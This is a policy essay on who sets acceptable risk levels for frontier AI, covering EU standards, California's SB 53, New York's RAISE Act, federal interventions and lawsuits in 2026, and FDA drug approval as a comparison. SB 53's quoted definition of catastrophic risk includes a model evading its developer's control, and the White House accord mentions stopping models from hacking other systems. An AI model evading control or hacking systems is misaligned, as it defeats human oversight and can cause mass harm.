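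ISO 31000 suits a company deciding whether to enter a new market, where the company itself bears most of the loss, but it is poorly suited to setting a weapons threshold. In their paper on open problems, Ziosi and colleagues describe a technique in this tradition that calculates the largest loss an organisation could absorb and still remain stable and able to pursue its aims. A rich developer could survive a disaster that killed many people elsewhere, so its capacity to bear risk is no guide to what those people would accept.

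The guide provides for consultation. In their 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues explain that this means inviting feedback in the expectation that it will influence decisions. They also explain that the standards separate the managers accountable for risk from the bodies that oversee them. Top management still has ultimate responsibility. Anthropic and OpenAI follow much the same pattern.

Guide 51 is a better starting point for public safety because it counts harm to people and refers to the values of society. But it does not provide a way to find out what those values are, so a committee or manufacturer has to interpret them and can do so without consulting anyone else.

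### Should a standards committee settle the question?

Critics have long objected that the Act leaves political questions to technical committees. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the real rule-making under the Act would happen in standardisation. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. Consumer groups and trade unions may take part through recognised European organisations, but the national standards bodies hold the votes.

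Some company involvement is unavoidable, because companies employ many of the people who know how AI systems fail, and a method written without them might be unworkable. Their presence is a greater problem when the committee decides how much discrimination or injury is tolerable, because their employers gain from lenient limits.

Defenders reply that elected lawmakers chose this arrangement. The Parliament and the member states passed the Act knowing that standards bodies would fill in the detail, and the Commission's request sets out what the standards must cover. The standards also face checks that have no equivalent for a company's safety framework. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a poor standard, and a member state or the Parliament can formally object to one. If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can write common specifications itself.

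The Commission's power to reject a draft standard is a good reason to let a committee write the method, but a weaker reason to let it choose the acceptable level of risk. The Commission could reject a draft that counted risks to the provider's business instead of risks to people, because that would plainly contradict the Act. But the Act requires only that residual risk be "acceptable", so officials would struggle to show that a lenient standard broke the law. Rejection also has a drawback, as it would leave providers without an approved method, and the EU has already postponed its rules once.

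The committee writing the European AI standard may not set acceptable risk levels at all. ISO 14971, the established risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. If the AI standard does the same, the companies on the committee will have less influence over acceptable risk than critics fear, because each provider will choose its own level and regulators will decide whether to challenge it.

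## The United States: disclosure laws, federal pressure and proposed standards

California's legislature put a figure on the harm that Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is meant to prevent. The bill became law in September 2025 and lets companies decide what likelihood of that harm is acceptable. The EU's AI Act also leaves that decision to companies, but it sets neither a maximum level of risk nor a figure for the harm. The federal government intervened more directly in 2026, when it made one company withdraw two models and asked another to limit a release, but it has not published the level of risk it was willing to accept.

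### The harm California defined

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, is mainly a disclosure law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

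- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The casualty figure in the bill fell from more than 100 people in an earlier draft to more than 50 in a later one, according to analyses by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature, an elected body with authority over Californians, then adopted the lower figure as the minimum severity of harm. That minimum is much lower than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

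The legislature also settled part of the argument over baselines. Its definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore excuse its model's answer by showing that a textbook gives similar information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot does. This stops the baseline for dangerous information from rising with each new release. The exclusion doesn't cover what a model does on its own, such as hacking.

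### The likelihood it left to developers

SB 53 does not set a probability at which a risk becomes "material", or limit the risk that may remain after safeguards. New York later adopted the same wording. Michael Borgia, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, thinks this wording lets companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable.

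An invented example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that five developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing an incident that kills more than 50 people. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such incident in ten years is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percent. If each developer accepts only 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about 0.05 percent. Both groups could comply fully with SB 53.

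Developers also choose their own capability thresholds. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how they define thresholds, apply safeguards and judge whether the safeguards are adequate before release. No official has to approve the framework. An earlier draft would have introduced outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law requires developers only to describe how they use third parties.

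SB 53's main achievement is to make a company's own framework binding. Previously, a company that ignored its framework mostly risked embarrassment. Now California's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company this requirement covers. The EU, by comparison, can fine a developer 3 percent of its turnover.

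Penalizing companies for breaking their own promises makes precise promises, which are easier to break, riskier than vague ones. A developer that commits to a 5 percent failure rate takes a legal risk that one promising "appropriate safeguards" largely avoids. A company can also loosen its framework without anyone's consent, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule allows changes like Anthropic's rewriting of its weapons threshold.

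California officials see somewhat more than the public does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and SB 53 does not give the Office power to stop a model it considers too dangerous. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but this protection does not extend to reports made to outside evaluators such as METR.

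Each year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. That review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figure of 50 people stays until the legislature changes it. Developers who want a higher figure can only lobby for one.

### New York removes its ban

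New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the deployment of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. American judges have long applied the word "unreasonable" to dangerous products and careless conduct, although it sets no numerical limit. The state's attorney general could have argued that a particular model posed such a risk, and the developer could have contested the claim.

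Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal with the legislature. The act she signed in December 2025 still contained the ban, but an amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 removed it. The state Senate approved the amendment by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The final act also omits third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

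The changes brought New York's law close to California's, as shown by a comparison based partly on Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

| | California | New York, June 2025 | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing | Annual revenue above $500 million |
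| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | 100 or more deaths, or $1 billion of damage | As in California |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No ban | Ban on deployment | No ban |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The ban was the only part of either law that limited how much risk a company could impose. New York's elected representatives adopted this loosely worded limit, then dropped it before it took effect. There were respectable reasons to drop it. A developer could not have known in advance what a New York court would consider unreasonable, and different rules in two large states would have made compliance harder.

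The amended act comes into force on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the act gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The office could perhaps demand fuller explanations of the thresholds companies choose, but it would probably struggle to impose its own acceptable risk level because the statute no longer contains a limit for it to interpret. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that members of the public cannot sue under the act.

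### A classified federal threshold

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine powerful models before release. The Federation of American Scientists policy paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, 2026) explains how it works. National security officials develop a classified benchmark for models' cyberattack abilities, and any model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

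This is a capability threshold like the ones in company frameworks, but the public can't read it. It covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, do the assessments. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The change would probably make the assessments more reliable, but it would not settle what chance of an attack the government should tolerate.

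### Two interventions in June and July

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government soon influenced releases in other ways. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

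These interventions show that the federal government can stop a frontier model. No safety framework gives an outsider that power. The EU has it but has not yet used it.

No published standard of acceptable risk appears to have guided either decision. So we can't tell whether Anthropic's models came back because the risk had fallen, because new evidence showed it had been low all along, or because officials decided to accept it. The difference matters to the next developer in the same position, which would have to improve its safeguards only in the first case.

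In August, the White House met leading AI companies to discuss how it would review models before launch. It had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller developers objected. The larger firms had attended the meeting, but small ones may have to comply with rules they have never seen. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

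### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page agreement at the White House. It goes by two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out.)

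The companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside evaluators would assess the models, and an independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on the controls.

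These are useful precautions, and several of the signatories already take some of them. But they cover how a company monitors its models and do not address how much risk it may accept. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to define intolerable risks and to hold back any model that exceeded them. The published accounts of the White House agreement do not mention a similar promise, so the agreement seems to be a step backwards on acceptable risk.

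The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that outsiders would find it hard to examine such complex models, and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. The models' complexity is a fair reason to rely on companies for much of the technical work, but not to let them choose the acceptable level of risk.

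Reactions differed on what should come next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the agreement only "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, says that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. The agreement does not rule out a stricter regime, since it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

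### Advice to California

Two proposals for stronger oversight followed in November 2026. One of them, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives advice on how to put California's SB 53 into practice. Most of its 13 writers worked at Carnegie, universities or research institutes. One has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires, and another to Anthropic. An adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. The writers disclose these moves, which are common in a small field, but the moves leave fewer experts who are clearly independent of both the companies and the state.

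Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's reliance on companies as a response to what they call an evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The evidence can inform stricter laws later.

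This is a good reason to hold back on detailed technical rules, but a less convincing reason to leave the acceptable risk level open. The legislature chose the figure of 50 people without waiting for better evidence, and it could have chosen a maximum likelihood the same way.

In their summary, Singer and colleagues say California still needs stronger ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that improves itself. They also consider how detailed company frameworks should be. They do not recommend in the summary that the state set an acceptable level of risk or minimum capability thresholds. Under the approach they describe, companies would continue to propose and adopt both.

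### A common hazard scale

The congressional proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would move that choice to the federal government. It objects that "companies are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous". The document is a policy outline with no bill number and no named authors or sponsors.

It proposes a common hazard scale for AI, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together write the scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would come with required safeguards, and the agencies would have to publish the levels within six months. Federal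 examiners based inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, would then check whether the safeguards matched the danger.

A hazard scale differs slightly from an acceptable risk level, because a hazard is anything that could cause harm, however unlikely the harm is. The biosafety system assigns the most dangerous viruses to its highest level, but the level alone does not specify how often a virus may escape. The accepted risk is implicit in the required safeguards. If the agencies required a lock that fails once in 10,000 years instead of one that fails once in 100 years, they would be accepting a hundredth of the risk.

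The proposal would still be a large change. If Congress gave the agencies this task by statute, public bodies would adopt one level for all developers, and a developer could not lower it to suit a new model. The outline describes which agencies would contribute expertise but does not mention public comment. The six-month timeline would also be very fast, given how late Europe's AI standards are.

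The agencies would test the scale against real incidents. This should work fairly well for hacking, since there were many incidents in 2026. There are far fewer for biological weapons, so the agencies would have to rely on the same uncertain estimates that the companies use.

The proposal's prospects are unclear. Duball described Congress as deadlocked in September, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Democrats then won back Congress in the midterms and stressed the need to regulate AI. They could pass a version of the scale next year, but Trump could veto it.

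### Asking a court to decide

On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

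The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. Judges often weigh the harm an activity causes against its usefulness.

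The plaintiffs want a judge to decide whether the risk is unreasonable, the question New York's legislature removed from the RAISE Act. SB 53 does not clearly prevent this. Its duties add to those under other laws, and it does not limit existing remedies, so a company can't defend itself just by saying it has published a framework.

The plaintiffs draw much of their evidence from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) calls the odds of disaster that AI developers give "intolerably high". It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The insurance point is strong because victims would bear most of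 the loss if neither the company nor its insurers could pay for a disaster.

Amodei's 25 percent was an estimate of how the whole technology might turn out, including models that don't exist yet and companies that are not in the case, which limits its use to a court. The court would need to know how much an order against five American developers would reduce that figure. The reduction might be modest if foreign developers carried on. The companies would probably also argue that a freeze would delay medical and scientific benefits.

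Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values. A judge might find such a conditional order easier to write than a complete halt. The order would also come closer to setting a standard, although a very demanding one if the court took "ensure" literally.

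In court, both sides could test the evidence in public, the judge would have to give reasons, and the losers could appeal. The White House has not offered the public such a process. But one state court would be making a decision with worldwide effects, based on evidence chosen by the parties, about a question that California's elected legislature had already answered with a disclosure law. By 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and none of the companies had filed a response.

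### Executive judgment and its limits

The federal approach has advantages over statutes and lawsuits. AI abilities change within months, and federal officials can act in days. They have intelligence about attackers that companies and courts lack. They can also reverse a mistake quickly, as they may have done with Anthropic's models. If the government published a detailed benchmark for hacking, it could help attackers, and developers could train their models to score below it. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Companies may well share bad news more readily with officials who don't threaten fines.

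Medicines regulators also rely on case-by-case judgment, but in the American version outsiders cannot check one decision against another. A company that has to withdraw a model cannot show that it meets a standard it doesn't know. Its competitors cannot tell whether they would be treated the same way, and the public cannot object that officials are accepting too much risk.

Secrecy also invites suspicion of political motives. Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters. That doesn't show that politics influenced the June order against Anthropic, but the government can't easily dispel the suspicion unless it can show that it followed a rule. An equally serious danger is that an administration that wants American companies to win the AI race could approve a dangerous model with little scrutiny, and outsiders would have no standard to hold it to.

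Most of the case for secrecy concerns the test, not the level of risk. The government could keep its hacking exercises classified and still announce that it will oppose the release of any model with more than, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that kills over 50 people. Attackers would learn nothing useful from this. With a published limit, Anthropic could have argued in June that its models met it, and anyone else could have argued that it was too high.

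## Medicines: a regulator weighs benefit against risk case by case

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, doesn't publish a general limit on acceptable risk either. It decides drug by drug, much as federal officials did with AI models in June 2026. But Congress gave the FDA a legal test to apply, and the agency publishes its reasons when it approves a drug.

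### Where the authority comes from

Congress set the legal test for new drugs in two stages, each after a disaster. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it, although they could go ahead if the agency did not object in time. Later, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. In 1962, Congress responded by also requiring companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

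Neither law defines "safe" as a level of risk. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that all drugs can do harm, so a company shows its drug is safe by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks. Congress decided who has to prove what, and left the FDA to decide how much harm a given benefit can justify. In 2012, Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured framework for this judgment, but specified that this would not change the criteria for approval.

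An FDA approval counts as ratification because a public body with legal authority over the people exposed accepts the risk of a specific drug for a specific use.

### The framework, step by step

FDA reviewers work through five headings. Under each of the first four, they record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons.

1. **The condition.** They consider how severe the disease is and which of its effects matter most to patients.
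2. **Current treatments.** They consider how well existing options work, how safe they are, and which patients they fail.
3. **Benefit.** They assess the size of the drug's effect, how long it lasts, and whether the trials measured something patients care about.
4. **Risk and risk management.** They assess how severe, likely and reversible the harms are, and whether warnings, monitoring or restrictions would reduce them.
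5. **Overall conclusion.** They judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, given the first two headings.

The framework has no formula for the last step. The FDA may accept a serious risk if patients have no other treatment, and is likely to accept much less risk in a preventive medicine for healthy people. The agency also tolerates more uncertainty when a disease is serious and treatments are lacking.

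The FDA weighs benefit against risk for the whole group of intended patients, so it can refuse a drug that some of them would choose to take. It may do so when the average benefit is modest and doctors can't predict who will suffer irreversible harm. The FDA considers patients' views but doesn't have to follow them.

In the European Union, by contrast, a committee of the European Medicines Agency, made up mainly of experts nominated by the member states, gives a scientific opinion on whether to authorise a medicine. The European Commission then consults representatives of the member states and takes the legally binding decision. It nearly always follows the opinion, and has to explain any departure from it. A political body is therefore formally responsible for the risk, but its decision is not fully separate from the scientific opinion, because the experts have already judged whether the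 benefits outweigh the risks.

### Natalizumab: a fatal risk that patients asked to take

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. When the FDA approved it in November 2004, about 1,100 patients with the disease had taken it for at least a year. None had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. Even if the true risk were 1 in 1,000, a group of that size would have no cases about a third of the time (0.999¹¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33).

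*Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, by Jones and Katz, reports that the first PML cases reached the FDA within weeks. By February 2005 there were three cases, two of them fatal. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew natalizumab, and the FDA halted the clinical trials. NIH's *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006) reports that investigators then examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug and found no new cases.

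This put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 for patients who had received an average of 18 monthly doses. The estimate was rough because it was based on only three cases. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. The drug's benefit was a 68 percent reduction in relapses over two years, more than twice that of the other main drugs, according to BioWorld's report from the hearing.

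The FDA's advisory committee on neurological drugs, a panel of outside experts, met for two days in March 2006 and heard three hours of public testimony. Most speakers were patients or their relatives, and nearly all of them wanted the drug back. Pamela Clark, who had travelled from Salt Lake City at her own expense, said that patients know the risks of experimental drugs but "also understand the risks of doing nothing." A doctor who had treated one of the patients who died called that patient's enrolment in the trial "incomprehensible", because nobody had clearly established that she had multiple sclerosis.

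Wray, in *PR View*, questioned whether patient advocacy should have so much influence over medical expertise. People who had done well on natalizumab were probably more likely to travel to the hearing. The testimony was therefore a poor guide to how often the drug helped, but better evidence of the risks some patients would accept.

The committee voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back. It also voted 7 to 5 to allow its use as a first treatment, according to FDAnews' *PANEL RECOMMENDS RETURNING TYSABRI TO MARKET*. The FDA was more cautious than that narrow majority. In June 2006, it approved the drug for patients who had not responded adequately to other treatments or could not tolerate them. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* and Jones and Katz describe the conditions:

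- Patients, prescribers, pharmacies and infusion centres all had to enrol in a programme run by the companies, which reported to the FDA.
- Patients had a brain scan before they started, check-ups after three and six months, and further check-ups every six months.
- Staff completed a checklist before every infusion. A worrying answer stopped the infusion unless the prescriber gave specific permission.
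- If a centre failed to return a patient's checklist, the manufacturer generally sent no more of the drug for that patient.

By June 2015, the observed risk was about four times the 2006 estimate and above the top of its confidence interval. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 confirmed cases worldwide by then, or 3.96 per 1,000 patients. Longer treatment probably explains much of the increase, because the risk rises with time on the drug, especially after two years.

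The FDA left natalizumab on the market and updated the label as evidence came in. Follow-up of patients helped identify who was most at risk of PML, and doctors can now test patients' blood for antibodies to the virus that causes it. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* puts the risk at 0.07 per 1,000 for patients without the antibodies. For those with them, it is 17 per 1,000 over six years, or 27 if they have previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system.

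Patients today can therefore make a much better-informed choice than those at the 2006 hearing. But the FDA never stated the highest risk it would accept, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have accepted a risk of 4 in 1,000 from the start or became more tolerant once many patients depended on the drug.

### Measuring how much risk patients accept

A survey can reach patients who would never travel to a hearing. In *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) asked 540 American adults with obesity to choose between hypothetical weight-loss devices that differed in weight loss, risk of death, and other features. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much weight loss would compensate for a given risk. A risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death to lose about 10 percent of body weight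 for five years.

The FDA sponsored the survey and used it in January 2015 when considering the Maestro system, an implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach. In the main trial, the treatment group lost 8.5 percentage points more of its excess weight than the control group, short of the target of 10. The FDA approved the implant anyway, partly because the survey showed that some patients would accept its risks for the expected weight loss.

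The survey did not show that the average patient would want the implant, but the FDA needed to know only that some patients would, since the others could decline it. The same method would be much less useful for a risk that people cannot decline, because the most risk-tolerant respondents would be choosing for everyone else.

### Aducanumab: approval against the committee's advice

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped its two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Later analysis found a benefit in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, the FDA asked the advisory committee that had considered natalizumab to assess these results. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* (2020) records the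 votes.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the positive trial, taken alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support the case? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all of this, can the positive trial serve as the main evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

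The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 by a different route, accelerated approval, which is for serious diseases. A company can obtain it by showing an effect on a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, but must confirm the benefit afterwards. Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, told the committee's chair that the reduction in plaque met this test and cited the "tremendous unmet medical need" (Dunn, 2021, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*).

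At the hearing, Dunn had told the committee that the FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate, according to BioSpace's *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval*. The committee therefore advised on whether the trials showed a benefit, but not on how much doubt about that benefit patients should have to accept, which was the question that decided the case. Scientists have no special authority on that question, and it was the one to which patients' testimony would have been most relevant.

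Congressional staff later found other problems. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), their report for the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a year. The two also wrote the advisory committee's briefing document together, and it did not adequately represent disagreement within the FDA. The agency switched to accelerated approval after an internal expert council responded unfavourably, and reviewed the drug under that route for only three weeks. It then approved aducanumab for everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had covered only the early stages of the disease. An internal FDA review found that the contacts with Biogen were appropriate but that the joint document was a mistake in this case.

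Three committee members resigned after the approval, Buntz (2021) reported in *Three members of FDA advisory committee resign after aducanumab approval*. *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that insurers, including Medicare (the public programme for older Americans), declined to cover the drug. In Europe, the medicines agency's committee recommended refusal, and Biogen withdrew its application.

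In January 2024, Biogen gave up aducanumab and ended the trial that the FDA had required, as a condition of approval, to confirm the drug's benefit. Biogen said that it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments and that safety and effectiveness were not the reason (Meglio, 2024, *Biogen Walks Away From Aducanumab to Prioritize Lecanemab and Alzheimer Disease Pipeline*). The trial ended without establishing whether the drug benefits patients. Few people had enrolled, according to Alzforum's *Adieu to Aduhelm*.

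Aducanumab does not seem typical. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a report by the health department's inspector general, examined 24 accelerated approvals for similar problems and identified concerns in three. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisory committees or both.

### Advisory committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA does not have to consult an advisory committee, and now does so much less often. About half of new drugs went before one in 2010, compared with 6 percent in 2021, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. The agency held 14 committee meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 the year before, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*.

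In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug evaluation, said of advisory committees on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed" (quoted in Allen (2025), *FDA Leaders Moving to Abandon Advisory Committee Reviews of Specific New Drugs*). He appeared to retreat from this and resigned in November during an investigation into his conduct, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Meetings take a lot of time to prepare, and FDA staff have usually studied the data more closely than the panel. But Robert Califf, a former commissioner, told KFF Health News that staff benefit from hearing other experts before they decide, and that the public should be able to follow the argument (also reported in Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs*).

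FDA drug committees resumed in April 2026 after a nine-month gap (BioSpace, *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*). In July, a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. There was little evidence that they were safe or useful (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The FDA had put people who promote peptides on the panel (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). A public hearing is a weak check if officials can choose members who already agree with them. In September, the FDA (2026) began recruiting new experts and consumer representatives nationwide for its committees.

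Patient and consumer representatives also have conflicts of interest. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) describes a study of nearly 240 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At almost 40 percent of them, at least one such representative had active ties to an advocacy group funded by drugmakers. At 11 percent, the group had received money from the company whose product was under review. These ties do not prove that anyone voted dishonestly, and patient groups have few other sources of money. But a regulator that wants to know how much risk patients will accept needs to hear from some who have no funding from the manufacturer.

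### What supports the FDA's authority, and what weakens it

Even without a committee, the FDA must apply a test written by elected legislators. It publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, so outsiders can examine its reasoning. A company can contest a refusal, first within the agency and then in court. The FDA can also add warnings, restrict a drug or withdraw approval when new evidence appears.

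Those who want a drug can appeal much more easily than those who fear it. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that doctors opposed to the abortion pill mifepristone had no standing to challenge the FDA's decisions on it, because they were not injured by them. This difference matters less for medicines, since people who distrust a drug can usually avoid it.

Industry fees weaken the FDA's independence. Drug companies pay for a large part of its reviews under a law that Congress renews every five years, and the agency negotiates performance goals with them before each renewal. FDA's *Enhancing Benefit-Risk Assessment in Regulatory Decision-Making* explains that the benefit-risk framework grew out of commitments made in one of these renewals. Companies pay whether or not the FDA approves their drugs, but the fees still give the agency a reason to keep its main funders reasonably satisfied.

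Political pressure has become the more urgent problem. Richard Pazdur, formerly the FDA's top drug regulator, left in December 2025 after concluding that politics was no longer kept separate from science. The commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in 2026, and the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him. On 30 November, Kennedy named another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The Senate has not confirmed her, so senators have had no chance to question her about how much risk she would accept.

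### Would an FDA for AI work?

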